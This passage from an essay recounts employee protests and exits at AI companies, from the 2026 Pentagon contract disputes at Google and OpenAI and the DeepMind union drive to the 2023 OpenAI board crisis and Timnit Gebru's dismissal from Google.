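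Unlike the Maven letter, this one addressed substitution directly. The signatories wrote that the government was trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in". They wanted to show each company's management that staff at the other also wanted a joint refusal. But a refusal by both companies would still have left the government with another supplier, because Elon Musk's company xAI had agreed earlier that week to supply models for classified work.

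### OpenAI's deal

On the same Friday, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in a memo that the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic. He also said publicly that the Pentagon should not be threatening companies with the Defense Production Act. That night, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon for classified work. The company said its terms protected those red lines, but outside lawyers soon pointed to loopholes, because the contract allowed "all lawful" use and based its limits largely on existing law and policy.

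Employees criticised the deal and some customers boycotted ChatGPT. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics hardware at OpenAI, resigned in early March. She objected to surveillance of Americans without a judge's approval and to weapons that kill without human authorisation, and she thought the company had rushed to announce the deal before defining the safeguards. According to Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026), Altman conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy" and began to amend it.

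The amendments mostly concerned surveillance. The new wording bars the intentional use of OpenAI's systems to spy on Americans, including by tracking them through personal data bought from brokers. Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement to use the systems. The terms on weapons changed little. OpenAI's models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control, so the Pentagon could narrow this restriction by changing its policy.

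OpenAI made a partial concession within days, far faster than Google had over Maven. Employees, customers and the press all objected to the deal at once, so it is hard to say how much of the credit belongs to staff. The concession covered surveillance of Americans, the issue that most directly affected ChatGPT's customers, but left the weapons terms that had troubled many researchers unchanged. That suggests customers mattered at least as much as staff. Altman also needed the Pentagon's consent to every change, so the remaining gaps may partly reflect what it would accept.

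### Google's classified contract

Google had been negotiating too, and some of its staff tried to stop the deal before it was signed. Turner's efforts had begun with a different government customer, the Department of Homeland Security. In January 2026, its officers shot dead two people, Renée Good and Alex Pretti, and Turner learned that Google sold cloud services to agencies within the department. Google had already ignored a large petition on the subject. He concluded that the company wouldn't much mind losing a hundred ordinary research engineers, but that a few people who were hard to replace could influence Sundar Pichai by threatening to quit.

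Turner therefore concentrated on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of the Gemini project. Dean and Hassabis had both signed a pledge in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. In late February, Turner and a few friends gathered about 250 signatures in a day or two on a private petition asking Dean to oppose the Pentagon's terms. In March, Dean signed a court brief by AI professionals in support of Anthropic, which made him the most senior person at Google to take a public position.

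Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal to give any executive willing to fight specific terms to ask for. It set limits on autonomous targeting and on profiling people who were not suspected of anything. Google's chief scientist would appoint a seven-member body to review contracts, with two seats for the cloud division, and the body could delay a deal by up to ten days. Managers could overrule it, but a yearly report to AI staff would disclose that they had. Hassabis told Turner to have two senior policy staff assess the proposal. Turner writes that they never gave him an assessment, and that senior managers kept assuring him Google would not sign an "all lawful use" deal. This is one participant's account, and he declines to describe his lunch with Dean, so what Dean asked of Pichai in private remains unknown.

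The 2018 protest against Maven still made Google a less attractive supplier to some Pentagon officials during the negotiations eight years later. A count of the decisions that protests reversed would not include this effect. The New York Times reported on 18 March that these officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven, and that the court brief had reminded them of it. They feared that Google might agree to broad terms and back out later. The protest may also have given Google's managers a reason to show the Pentagon that they would not yield to staff again.

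On 27 April, Google staff sent Pichai an open letter asking him to refuse all classified work. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) quotes the letter as saying, "As people working on AI, we know that these systems can centralize power". The staff's demand went further than Anthropic's two limits. They argued that Google could not see how the military used its models on a classified network, or stop uses it objected to, so only a complete refusal could guarantee that the models would not be used in those ways.

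DeepMind staff coordinated the letter. More than 560 people had signed it when it went out, and Semafor's *Google staff protest AI-Pentagon deal* (2026) put the figure at more than 600 the next day. The Irish Times reported that about two-fifths of the signatories worked in AI and a similar share in the cloud division, which would sell the service. About twenty were directors, vice-presidents or other senior staff. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the total had reached about 1,000 by early May. Alphabet then had roughly 190,000 employees, so about one in 200 had signed, compared with nearly one in 20 over Maven. Some employees had never heard of the letter or the contract because Google hadn't told them about either.

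Google signed the contract within hours of receiving the letter, IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reported. Google had earlier proposed conditions similar to Anthropic's, according to Semafor, but the contract includes only a weak form of them. It describes mass surveillance within the United States, and autonomous weapons that lack proper human oversight, as purposes for which Google's AI is "not intended" and "should not be used". Legal experts told Nolan that this wording places no enforceable duty on the Pentagon.

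| Company | Surveillance within the US | Autonomous weapons | Control over the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (refused the new terms) | Insisted on a ban on mass surveillance | Insisted on a ban on use in lethal autonomous weapons | Would have kept its contractual limits |
| OpenAI (as amended) | Bars intentional surveillance of Americans, including through purchased data | Bars independent control of weapons only where law or Pentagon policy requires a human | The published parts do not oblige OpenAI to loosen its safety filters |
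| Google | States that the AI "should not be used" for mass surveillance, without a binding duty | States the same about weapons without appropriate human oversight | Google must adjust its safety filters at the government's request and cannot veto lawful uses |

OpenAI has published only part of its contract, so the comparison may be too favorable to it. Even so, OpenAI's staff and customers obtained a written limit on surveillance, and Google's staff did not. Google also attracted less attention. It signed two months later, after most of the anger had fallen on OpenAI, and it did not announce the deal to its employees.

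Google replied in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the US military and would continue to do so. The memo did not explicitly acknowledge the new agreement, and Google did not meet the letter's demand. Google had, however, stopped bidding for a separate Pentagon contract involving drones, apparently after an ethics review. Turner accepts that this shows the company's internal reviews can sometimes block a project. He doubts that they can do much about a general-purpose contract, because reviewers cannot weigh the harm of uses that nobody will describe to them.

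### The companies' case

The companies' main argument is that in a democracy voters choose the government, legislatures and courts set its limits, and neither a company nor its staff has a mandate to add further limits to national defence. Altman defended OpenAI's agreement partly on this ground. The Pentagon likewise maintained that it should be free to use AI for "all lawful uses". It also worries that a supplier that can withdraw a tool over an ethical disagreement might do so in the middle of a war. Someone who opposes military AI under one administration might support it under another, or in a country under attack.

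Protesters can accept most of this and still object that the law has not caught up with AI. Legal experts told Nolan that US authorities may legally buy people's personal data from brokers and use AI to assemble it into detailed profiles, although several laws appear to prohibit mass surveillance. A contract that allows "all lawful uses" therefore permits much that legislators may never have considered. Chatham House observes that companies and officials are using contract negotiations, not legislation, to settle questions such as whether AI may kill without human oversight. This is a reason not to leave the matter to companies, but equally a reason not to treat an "all lawful uses" clause as a democratic decision. The Internet Governance Project adds that flexible terms can gradually erode human judgement without anyone clearly breaking the law.

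A company that turns down a government contract leaves the government free to buy elsewhere, build its own system or pass a law, so it is not overruling the government. The Pentagon let Google leave Maven in 2018, but in 2026 it punished Anthropic for refusing, and executives at other companies could reasonably fear the same. Nolan reports that Google could point to significant legal and business risks if it rejected the terms.

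Executives can also argue that refusal achieves little because rivals will do the work anyway, and the events of 2026 largely support them. OpenAI announced its deal on the day of Anthropic's deadline. By early May, the Pentagon had agreements with Google and six other companies to use their AI on classified networks, according to AFP's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026). Suppliers also have plenty of money to gain. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) counted more than $5.8 billion earmarked for nine AI companies' Pentagon work in the last fiscal year.

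But it can still matter which company supplies the military. The government gave the military and its contractors six months to stop using Anthropic's products, which suggests that replacing them took some effort. OpenAI's and Google's terms also differ, so a company that agrees to sell can still obtain limits that its competitor did not. Turner thinks Google could have offered the Pentagon defensive uses while refusing others, or signed and then lobbied Congress for safeguards. The Pentagon might well have rejected a defensive-only offer, as it rejected Anthropic's limits, but Google would not have needed its consent to lobby Congress.

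### Resignations after the deal

DeepMind scientist Andreas Kirsch told a reporter he was "incredibly ashamed" of the contract. Others left. In June 2026 a Google director resigned over the company's Pentagon work, calling the decision "unavoidable" and accusing management of having lost its moral compass (Collins, 2026, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*).

Turner published his account on 15 July, and much of it concerns well-known colleagues who stayed. He argues that Hassabis and others who had signed the 2018 pledge should explain how the contract was compatible with it, say openly that they no longer held to the pledge, or quit. The usual defence of staying is that people who stay can prevent worse decisions. Turner concedes that Hassabis may have done so, but asks what his staying had achieved, since the contract contained no binding limit. This argument is strong against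 anyone who claims to have influenced the terms, but weaker against someone who stays to influence later decisions, about which nobody yet has evidence.

Dean left Google on 5 August, despite Pichai's efforts to keep him. Turner praised him for honouring his pledge, but noted that no public information connected the departure to the Pentagon contract. Hassabis stepped down as chief executive the same day, and Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, described a laboratory with serious business problems. Without a stated reason, Dean's departure cannot count as exit in protest. A threat to leave in April, when Google was deciding whether to sign, might have had some force, but by August it was too late to affect the terms.

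Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind in London, first protested over Nimbus. She used AI to route electricity more efficiently, and she returned from maternity leave in August 2025 determined to raise the war in Gaza. She wrote to her immediate team, asking how they could work on "AI for good" without discussing Nimbus. A senior manager refused to put Nimbus on a team meeting's agenda. She told Breese that when she posted news articles in internal channels, the company deleted those that contained the word "genocide", citing a policy against aggressive language.

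Liguori signed the April letter to Pichai. After news of the Pentagon contract broke, she stopped working, using sick leave and holiday, and formally resigned on 20 October 2026. In a farewell letter she urged colleagues to "stay human" and wrote that general-purpose AI, developed in a race, would do society more harm than good. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, contrasts her reasons with those of researchers who had quit over fears that AI might one day turn against humanity. Liguori objected to contracts already in force and was particularly worried that they did not require enough human oversight of the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it.

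The BBC reported her disclosures in October. She spoke out even though her contract forbade her to criticise the company for life. In early November a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce that clause against people who criticise it after leaving. This quick concession made it safer to speak about the military contracts but left the contracts in place.

### The union drive at DeepMind

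Some DeepMind staff had meanwhile decided they needed a more permanent form of pressure. On 5 May 2026, a week after the Pentagon deal, employees in the UK asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) described this as a bid to form the first union at a frontier AI laboratory. The CWU said the workers wanted to stop Israel and the US military from using Google's AI.

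Unlike a petition, a recognised union legally obliges the employer to keep negotiating, even after the original organisers have left. The organisers want a collective agreement that would let employees refuse particular projects on ethical grounds, such as technology that could help a government kill civilians indiscriminately or conduct surveillance. Two of them told Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, that Gaza had prompted much of the campaign, though one had joined out of a wider concern about AI and authoritarian governments, including the US government.

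Google and the unions met several times about voluntary recognition but did not agree. John Chadfield of the CWU complained that management had left the matter to human resources staff, who treated it as a box-ticking exercise. On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that handles such disputes in Britain, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. Google replied that it respected employees' right to make an informed choice, had listened to those for and against a union, and had acted in good faith throughout, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026).

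In November, Google agreed to let a different union, Prospect, recruit in its UK offices, after a new law gave unions a right of access to workplaces (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*). Employees told Steinhorn that bad publicity from Liguori's disclosures may have made managers more cautious about opposing the organisers, though the company had earlier tried to persuade staff that unions were undemocratic.

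At the start of December the organisers were preparing for a vote among 1,000 to 1,200 employees. They needed more votes in favour than against, and hoped that over half of those eligible would take part. But winning might not give them a say over military work. Management says a union could negotiate only over matters such as holiday pay and hours, and this position has a sound legal basis. When Britain's Central Arbitration Committee orders recognition, the employer must bargain over pay, hours and holidays, but over other subjects only if it agrees to. The organisers would therefore have to persuade Google to accept a clause on refusing projects, or pressure it into accepting one through industrial action. British law protects strikes over matters such as working conditions and duties, so it may be easier to strike for a right to refuse certain work than for the cancellation of a Pentagon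 contract.

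## Leaving together: the founding of Anthropic and the OpenAI staff letter of November 2023

A company can ignore a petition and still expect the employees who signed it to keep working. If they leave together, the company may be unable to finish its next model or keep its products running. Leaving as a group is also easier for the employees, because they keep their colleagues and can continue the same work elsewhere. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI as a group, and in November 2023 almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave unless the board brought back Sam Altman, whom it had just fired.

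### The founding of Anthropic

Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice president of research and had led the work on GPT-3, its 2020 large language model. His sister Daniela was vice president of safety and policy. Both left in 2020, and the next year they founded Anthropic with other former OpenAI employees, including Jack Clark, who had run OpenAI's policy work, and Tom Brown, the lead author of the GPT-3 paper.

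At first neither side called the departures a protest. OpenAI announced in December 2020 that Amodei and a handful of colleagues were planning a project with less product development and more research, and that it supported them. Amodei's explanations grew blunter as the two companies became rivals. He had wanted to build a more trusted model, according to Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023). In a later interview, summarised by The Decoder, he said he had stopped believing that OpenAI's leaders were sincere. Although he ran its most important project, people above him decided how to govern the company, what safety studies to do and when to release models. By June 2026, Business Today (2026) reported, he saw no point in arguing with people whose vision he didn't share and whom he didn't trust, and thought each side should pursue its own plans.

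These later accounts come from a competitor with an interest in looking like the responsible one, but Amodei's distrust of Altman dates from his time at OpenAI. He compiled memos about Altman's conduct while he worked there, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026). A less flattering account of Amodei comes from Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, who wrote in 2023 that Amodei had wanted to run all of the company's research and to have its president, Greg Brockman, fired. Sutskever had heard this second-hand, and he admitted in a deposition in October 2025 that he didn't know exactly what Amodei had asked for. If the story is right, the dispute was about power as well as safety. The two are hard to separate, because whoever ran the research would have had a large say in how carefully OpenAI did it.

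Little evidence suggests that the departure made OpenAI more cautious. Court exhibits examined by GeekWire show that OpenAI agreed in March 2021 to take up to $2 billion more from Microsoft. In 2022, according to notes by Mira Murati, a senior executive, the goal people inside the company cited most often was $100 million in revenue. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and two board members learned of the launch from social media. OpenAI might have taken the same course if the group had stayed, because it needed a lot of money for computing power. But, as in Hirschman's declining school, the departure left fewer senior people inclined to object.

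The founders' departure changed the industry far more. By September 2023 Anthropic had raised billions of dollars from Google, Amazon and Salesforce, and by December 2025 it was worth $183 billion and many businesses preferred its models, according to Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*. Researchers who disliked OpenAI's approach could now work for another frontier company, and some who left OpenAI's safety teams in 2024 joined Anthropic. Anthropic's founders could also set their own terms, and in 2026 they refused the Pentagon's terms.

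But they had also added a strong competitor to a race that many of them thought was dangerous. In February 2026, Amodei conceded that his company struggled to balance safety against commercial pressure (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*). Whether Anthropic's founding made AI safer depends on whether its example restrains other companies more than its competition speeds them up, and nobody has found a convincing way to measure either effect.

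Other people who left OpenAI have founded rivals, with less sign of protest. Elon Musk wanted control of OpenAI under a new structure, but the founders failed to agree on one. He left the board in early 2018 and later started xAI. Sutskever left in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence. He testified that he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better. Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, now runs Thinking Machines Lab, according to The Verge (2026). Sutskever and Murati had both helped start the crisis in which OpenAI's staff threatened to leave.

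### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's commercial arm answered to the board of a nonprofit. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who sat on that board, explained in The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024) that its purpose was to make sure the company's public mission came before profits and investors' interests. Microsoft had invested $13 billion but had no board seat.

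In autumn 2023 Sutskever, who was also a director, wrote a 52-page memo about Altman at the independent directors' request, using screenshots largely from Murati. According to Piedmont Exedra's (2026) report from the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment unsuited to developing safe AI. Toner has said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about safety processes and did not disclose that he owned OpenAI's start-up fund. Altman has responded to her complaint about the launch of ChatGPT by saying that the directors had been discussing a chat product for months. He acknowledged that he probably didn't email them about that release.

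On Thursday 16 November four directors signed the document dismissing Altman: Sutskever, Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, the founder of the question-and-answer site Quora. They told Murati that night that she would be interim chief executive. Altman found out at noon on Friday, when the board published a short statement saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft had learned ten to fifteen minutes before he did.

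The board also removed Brockman as a director. He resigned from the company that day, as did Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and a few other researchers. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote in an email that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign too.

By Saturday evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., to employ Altman and anyone who followed him. Meanwhile, the board discussed a merger with Anthropic that could have put Dario Amodei in charge of the company he had left three years earlier, according to Drew, who covered Sutskever's deposition. Sutskever opposed the idea. He recalled that the talks were extremely brief and ended because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

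Altman spent Sunday negotiating his return, with Murati now on his side. The directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. That night Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft "together with colleagues", as Fortune (2023) reported.

*Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) describes 78 text messages that Altman and Murati exchanged between Sunday evening and Monday morning. In one, Altman asked whether it was time to send the board the employees' letter. Murati answered that it "wouldn't matter", because the directors "don't care if everyone quits". Staff may still have started the letter, but Altman knew about it before it was public and discussed when to send it.

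The letter came out on Monday 20 November. The signatories called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI", as quoted in InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*. They demanded that the directors resign and bring back Altman and Brockman. Otherwise, they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft's new subsidiary, where Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for every OpenAI employee, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns*. Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed, four days after he had agreed to dismiss Altman.

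Tech Monitor reported an early count of 505 signatures, and McKay posted updates through the day in *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement*. The last figure below comes from The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

| Time on 20 November | Signatures | Share of 770 employees |
|---|---|---|
| Early reports | 505 | 66% |
| 11:45 a.m. | More than 650 | 84% |
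| 2:11 p.m. | More than 700 | 91% |
| 6:58 p.m. | More than 737 | 96% |
| End of the day | 747 | 97% |

The Associated Press could not confirm that every signature came from an employee, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), but nobody has seriously disputed the letter's scale. A far smaller share of Google's staff had signed the letter against Project Maven.

The board was still holding out on Monday night. On Tuesday the argument turned to who would replace the directors, and Altman asked Microsoft about the candidates by text message. Nadella rejected one with "No", and Scott gave another a "strong strong no". They settled on Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, and D'Angelo stayed on. OpenAI announced Altman's return that night.

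Toner and McCauley left the board and Sutskever lost his seat. Meyer (2023) noted in *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft* that Altman had to accept an internal investigation of his conduct. OpenAI announced in March 2024 that the investigators had found a breakdown of trust but nothing that required his removal, and he rejoined the board. The outcome was still a reversal, although one of the directors the staff wanted out remained. It has lasted, with Altman still running OpenAI three years later.

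### Why the board gave way

Sutskever testified in his deposition that he hadn't expected employees to feel strongly either way about the dismissal. At the trial, he said he had feared that the resulting instability would destroy the company, and he called his reversal "a Hail Mary" (a last desperate attempt). Fortune (2026) reported that he had signed the staff letter for the same reason.

Some investors were also thinking of writing down their OpenAI holdings to zero, which seemed designed to push the directors out, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. Microsoft made the staff's threat much easier to carry out by offering to hire all of them, under the boss they wanted. Hundreds of people who resign together normally have to find jobs separately, and many end up in different places. Microsoft put the cost of its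 offer at about $25 billion, and Siegler notes that the figure rose to $29 billion with Sutskever's stake included.

Microsoft was generous partly because Nadella feared that the staff would leave for a competitor or that Altman would start one. He testified that "we wanted to hang on to the band", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. Jones (2023), in *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent*, named the head of the software company Salesforce as another who already saw a chance to recruit OpenAI's researchers.

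But Microsoft and the investors also depended on the staff. If Altman and Brockman had been the only ones to move, OpenAI could have carried on under Shear with its models, customers and most of its researchers. The directors had already withstood a weekend of pressure from Microsoft and investors, and they gave way the day after the staff letter. The letter was probably decisive, though it might well have failed without Microsoft's offer.

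### Why almost everyone signed

Some of the support for Altman was plainly sincere. Pachocki and the others who resigned on Friday did so before Microsoft had promised anyone a job. Many employees posted hearts for Altman and the phrase "OpenAI is nothing without its people". Noam Brown, a research scientist who signed the letter, wrote that everyone at the company was united. Toner, who had reason to look for worse motives, accepts that many people loved their team, cared about their work and didn't want the company to fall apart.

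Employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back. They were about to sell some of their shares to investors, including the firm Thrive Capital, at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The sale was due to close at the start of December, and no money had changed hands. SemiAnalysis put the holdings of key employees at $10 million or more each. Fortune (2023) judged the deal "as good as dead" without Altman. Within hours of the dismissal, Thrive suspended its investment and suggested that it would go ahead only if Altman returned, according to an article saved on Readwise.

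This gave employees a strong reason to want Altman back, but a weaker one to leave. Microsoft's estimate allowed for matching their pay and unvested shares, but on Monday they had been assured only of jobs, and Fortune thought they stood to lose a lot by moving. They had also written only that they "may" resign. Many would probably have gone, but nobody knows how many, because the board conceded before they had to choose.

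The board's handling of the dismissal did a lot to turn staff against it. The signatories objected to how the directors had removed Altman, and the directors never gave the staff a clear account of what he had done. The signatories were also angry that, when executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed if he didn't return, the board replied that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. Sutskever confirmed in his deposition that Toner had said something of the kind. A nonprofit with a mission to benefit humanity could reach that conclusion about its own company, but its employees were unlikely to take it well without hearing the reasons. Sutskever himself thought the process was rushed, which he put down to the directors' inexperience. Toner says they had to act in secret because Altman would have done everything in his power to stop them if he had suspected anything.

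Employees therefore had to take sides while knowing less than the board, though staff who put pressure on a company usually know more. Murati could have told them more, but she seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team that her own complaints had contributed to the decision, Toner testified. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati has stood by her criticisms of Altman but says they were entirely about management. McCauley testified that the directors were meanwhile hearing reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

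Some employees also signed under pressure from colleagues. People who hesitated received imploring calls and messages, according to the article on Readwise. Toner says that employees had seen Altman retaliate against critics and feared what would happen if they opposed his return and he came back anyway. She is a party to the dispute, and no survey of the signatories exists to test her claim. But some such pressure is plausible, because by Monday night only 23 people had not signed, and anyone with the list of signatures and a staff directory could identify them.

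These motives probably mattered at different stages. Loyalty and anger best explain the people who resigned on Friday and those who organised the letter. The last few hundred signatures are weaker evidence of what employees thought, because by then signing was both safe and profitable. The letter's 97% support therefore doesn't show that nearly all the staff thought the board was wrong about Altman.

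### Staff against the overseers

In the disputes at Google, employees tried to restrain executives, whereas OpenAI's staff helped reinstate an executive whom the board had dismissed. Only the board had the authority to dismiss him, and its directors were meant to resist commercial pressure. The staff's threat to leave, backed by the company's largest investor, made it impossible for the board to enforce its decision.

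In their defence, the staff could reasonably argue that a board can't serve the mission if the company collapses, and that a decision this large needed an explanation. It was also far from obvious that AI would be safer if several hundred researchers moved to Microsoft, where no nonprofit board would oversee them. Sutskever, who had wanted Altman gone for at least a year, eventually agreed that destroying OpenAI would not serve its mission.

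The staff's success in restoring Altman left a weaker check on the company. Nadella acknowledged at the trial that he had vetoed some candidates for the new board and approved others. California Insider reported his testimony that he had proposed "mostly general business leaders" because he "didn't think the challenge was safety". Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until the end of 2024, testified that the new directors had less safety experience than those they replaced. OpenAI later added Zico Kolter, who chairs the board's safety committee, which partly addresses her concern. But any director who considers dismissing Altman now knows that most of the directors who did so in 2023 lost their seats.

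Employees who want an AI company to be more cautious would find this success hard to repeat. The signatories each had a job waiting if they lost, and they had the support of the chief executive they were defending, most senior managers and the main investor. All three would probably oppose staff who threatened to leave unless OpenAI delayed a profitable model, and if those staff won, their shares might be worth less.

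## Dismissals and other ways companies weaken protest

OpenAI's staff won back their chief executive within five days, but a protest at Google three years earlier achieved less. Timnit Gebru, a researcher who studied the harms of AI, lost her job at Google after she resisted an order to withdraw a paper. Almost 2,700 employees protested, and Google responded with an apology and some new procedures. Within three months it had also fired Margaret Mitchell, who led a team with Gebru. Companies have also weakened protest by gentler means, restricting what employees may discuss or look up at work and signing contracts that make it hard to give in to staff later.

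### The Ethical AI team

When Gebru joined Google in September 2018, she was known for a study showing that facial recognition products made far more mistakes on dark-skinned women than on white men, and for co-founding Black in AI, a group for Black researchers. She and Mitchell led about a dozen people who studied AI's effects on society, and the team sometimes changed what Google sold. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) credits the team with helping to persuade Google to limit its facial recognition service to identifying public figures for vetted media customers. Google gave up possible revenue by doing this, since Microsoft and Amazon were selling such services for almost any purpose.

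The two women also complained repeatedly about how Google treated women and Black employees. Bloomberg's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog* describes a lunch in late 2018 where they raised sexual harassment and bias against women with Jeff Dean, who then ran Google's AI research. Dean was sceptical but promised to follow up. He helped Gebru win a promotion in spring 2020, but some colleagues found her confrontational. Her research and her complaints about the workplace annoyed some of the same managers, so it is hard to say which led to her losing her job.

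### What "Stochastic Parrots" argued

In September 2020 Gebru began a paper with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, about large language models, which learn to predict text by training on enormous amounts of it. Google already used its own language model, BERT, in its search engine. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) reviewed existing research, without running new experiments, and asked whether the benefits of ever larger models outweighed the drawbacks.

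One problem the paper raised was energy use. An earlier study had estimated that an unusually energy-intensive way of training a language model emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while the average person is responsible for about five tonnes a year. Training an ordinary version of BERT took about as much energy as a flight across the United States. The paper argued that the benefits of language models go mainly to people who are already well off, while climate change hits poor communities first.

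Training data from the internet overrepresents young people and people in rich countries, and English text also overrepresents racist and sexist views. Developers were collecting so much data that nobody could document what it contained, which made it hard to check for bias.

The title compares a language model to a parrot that repeats likely sequences of words without understanding them. People readily find meaning in fluent text, so they may trust output that is false or prejudiced. The paper cites a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook's software mistranslated his "good morning" as "attack them". It also warned that the race to build larger models was drawing researchers away from work on systems that understand language. Language models have since become far more capable than the comparison with parrots suggests, but the paper's points about energy and undocumented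 data do not depend on that comparison.

Bender and colleagues recommended that developers build datasets only as large as they could document, report the energy they used, and consider how a project might fail before starting it. An academic who read the submitted draft told Simonite it was "middle of the road". Still, following its advice would have slowed work on language models, which Google was about to rely on much more heavily. In May 2021 the company announced a larger role for them in its search engine and voice assistant.

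### The dispute over the paper

Google's researchers need internal approval before they submit a paper to a conference. Gebru asked for it on 7 October 2020 and received it a day later. Dean later complained that reviewers had been given one day's notice instead of the required two weeks. The group behind the 2018 walkout responded with figures from Google's review records, which Vice reported, showing that most approvals came just before the deadline and 41% came after it. Gebru had also told Dean and the communications department about the paper while she was writing it.

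In late November, Megan Kacholia, a vice president, ordered Gebru to retract the paper or remove the names of its Google authors by the 27th. Kacholia gave Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, a document listing criticisms of the paper, which he was to read to Gebru but not send her. According to Gebru's notes, the criticisms included that the paper treated some topics casually and portrayed the technology too bleakly. Gebru wrote a six-page reply asking how she could revise the paper.

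Dean's main public objection was that the paper had ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) found that the draft had 128 references and mentioned some of this research, but argued that it was not enough. The conference later accepted the paper. A gap in the references would normally lead to a request for changes, so Dean's objection doesn't explain an order to withdraw it. It remains unclear who wanted the paper stopped. Some employees suspected managers protecting search and advertising, and others blamed rival teams that also worked on responsible AI.

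On 1 December Gebru sent two emails. In one she offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and made future reviews more transparent. Otherwise, she said, she would leave once she had prepared her team. The other email went to a mailing list for women in Google's AI laboratory and their allies. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces it in full. Gebru told the list's members to stop writing documents about diversity because "it doesn't make a difference", and to think about pressure from outside the company, such as Congress.

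Kacholia rejected the offer the next day and ended Gebru's employment immediately. She wrote that parts of the email to the list were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Gebru, who was on holiday, learned of her supposed resignation from a member of her team.

Google has always maintained that Gebru resigned, while she has maintained that Google fired her. Vice noted that under California law, an employee who gives a future leaving date counts as fired if the employer removes them at once. Gebru's case fits that rule imperfectly, because she had offered to agree on a date but had not named one. But Google chose the day, refused the handover she proposed, and cited her conduct as a reason to act quickly, so "resigned" is misleading even though she had threatened to leave.

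Google had a case for letting Gebru go. As a manager, she had set conditions for staying, one of which would have revealed which colleagues had criticised her paper. She had also urged hundreds of people to stop work on company programmes. Google told Simonite that managers had been guarded about the feedback partly because they feared she would spread it. But Google did not need to remove her overnight, and doing so brought the paper far more attention than presenting it at a conference would have.

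When the paper appeared in March 2021, it listed one author as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether" and did not name three other Google employees who had worked on it.

### The firing of Mitchell

After Gebru left, Mitchell wrote a script to search her own work email for evidence that Google had discriminated against Gebru. Google locked her out of its systems in January, Fortune (2021) reported, and fired her on 19 February, accusing her of breaking its code of conduct and security policies. Google said she had removed confidential business documents and "private data of other employees", according to Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021). A person familiar with the events told Bloomberg that Mitchell had been sending her correspondence with Gebru to private accounts. Her lawyers said Google fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender.

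Both explanations could be true. Large companies forbid managers to copy colleagues' data to outside accounts, and Google had a legitimate reason to enforce that rule. But Gebru had just lost access to her email without warning, so Mitchell had reason to save evidence while she could. Google's statement did not identify the documents, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the breach was.

### The staff's response and Google's concessions

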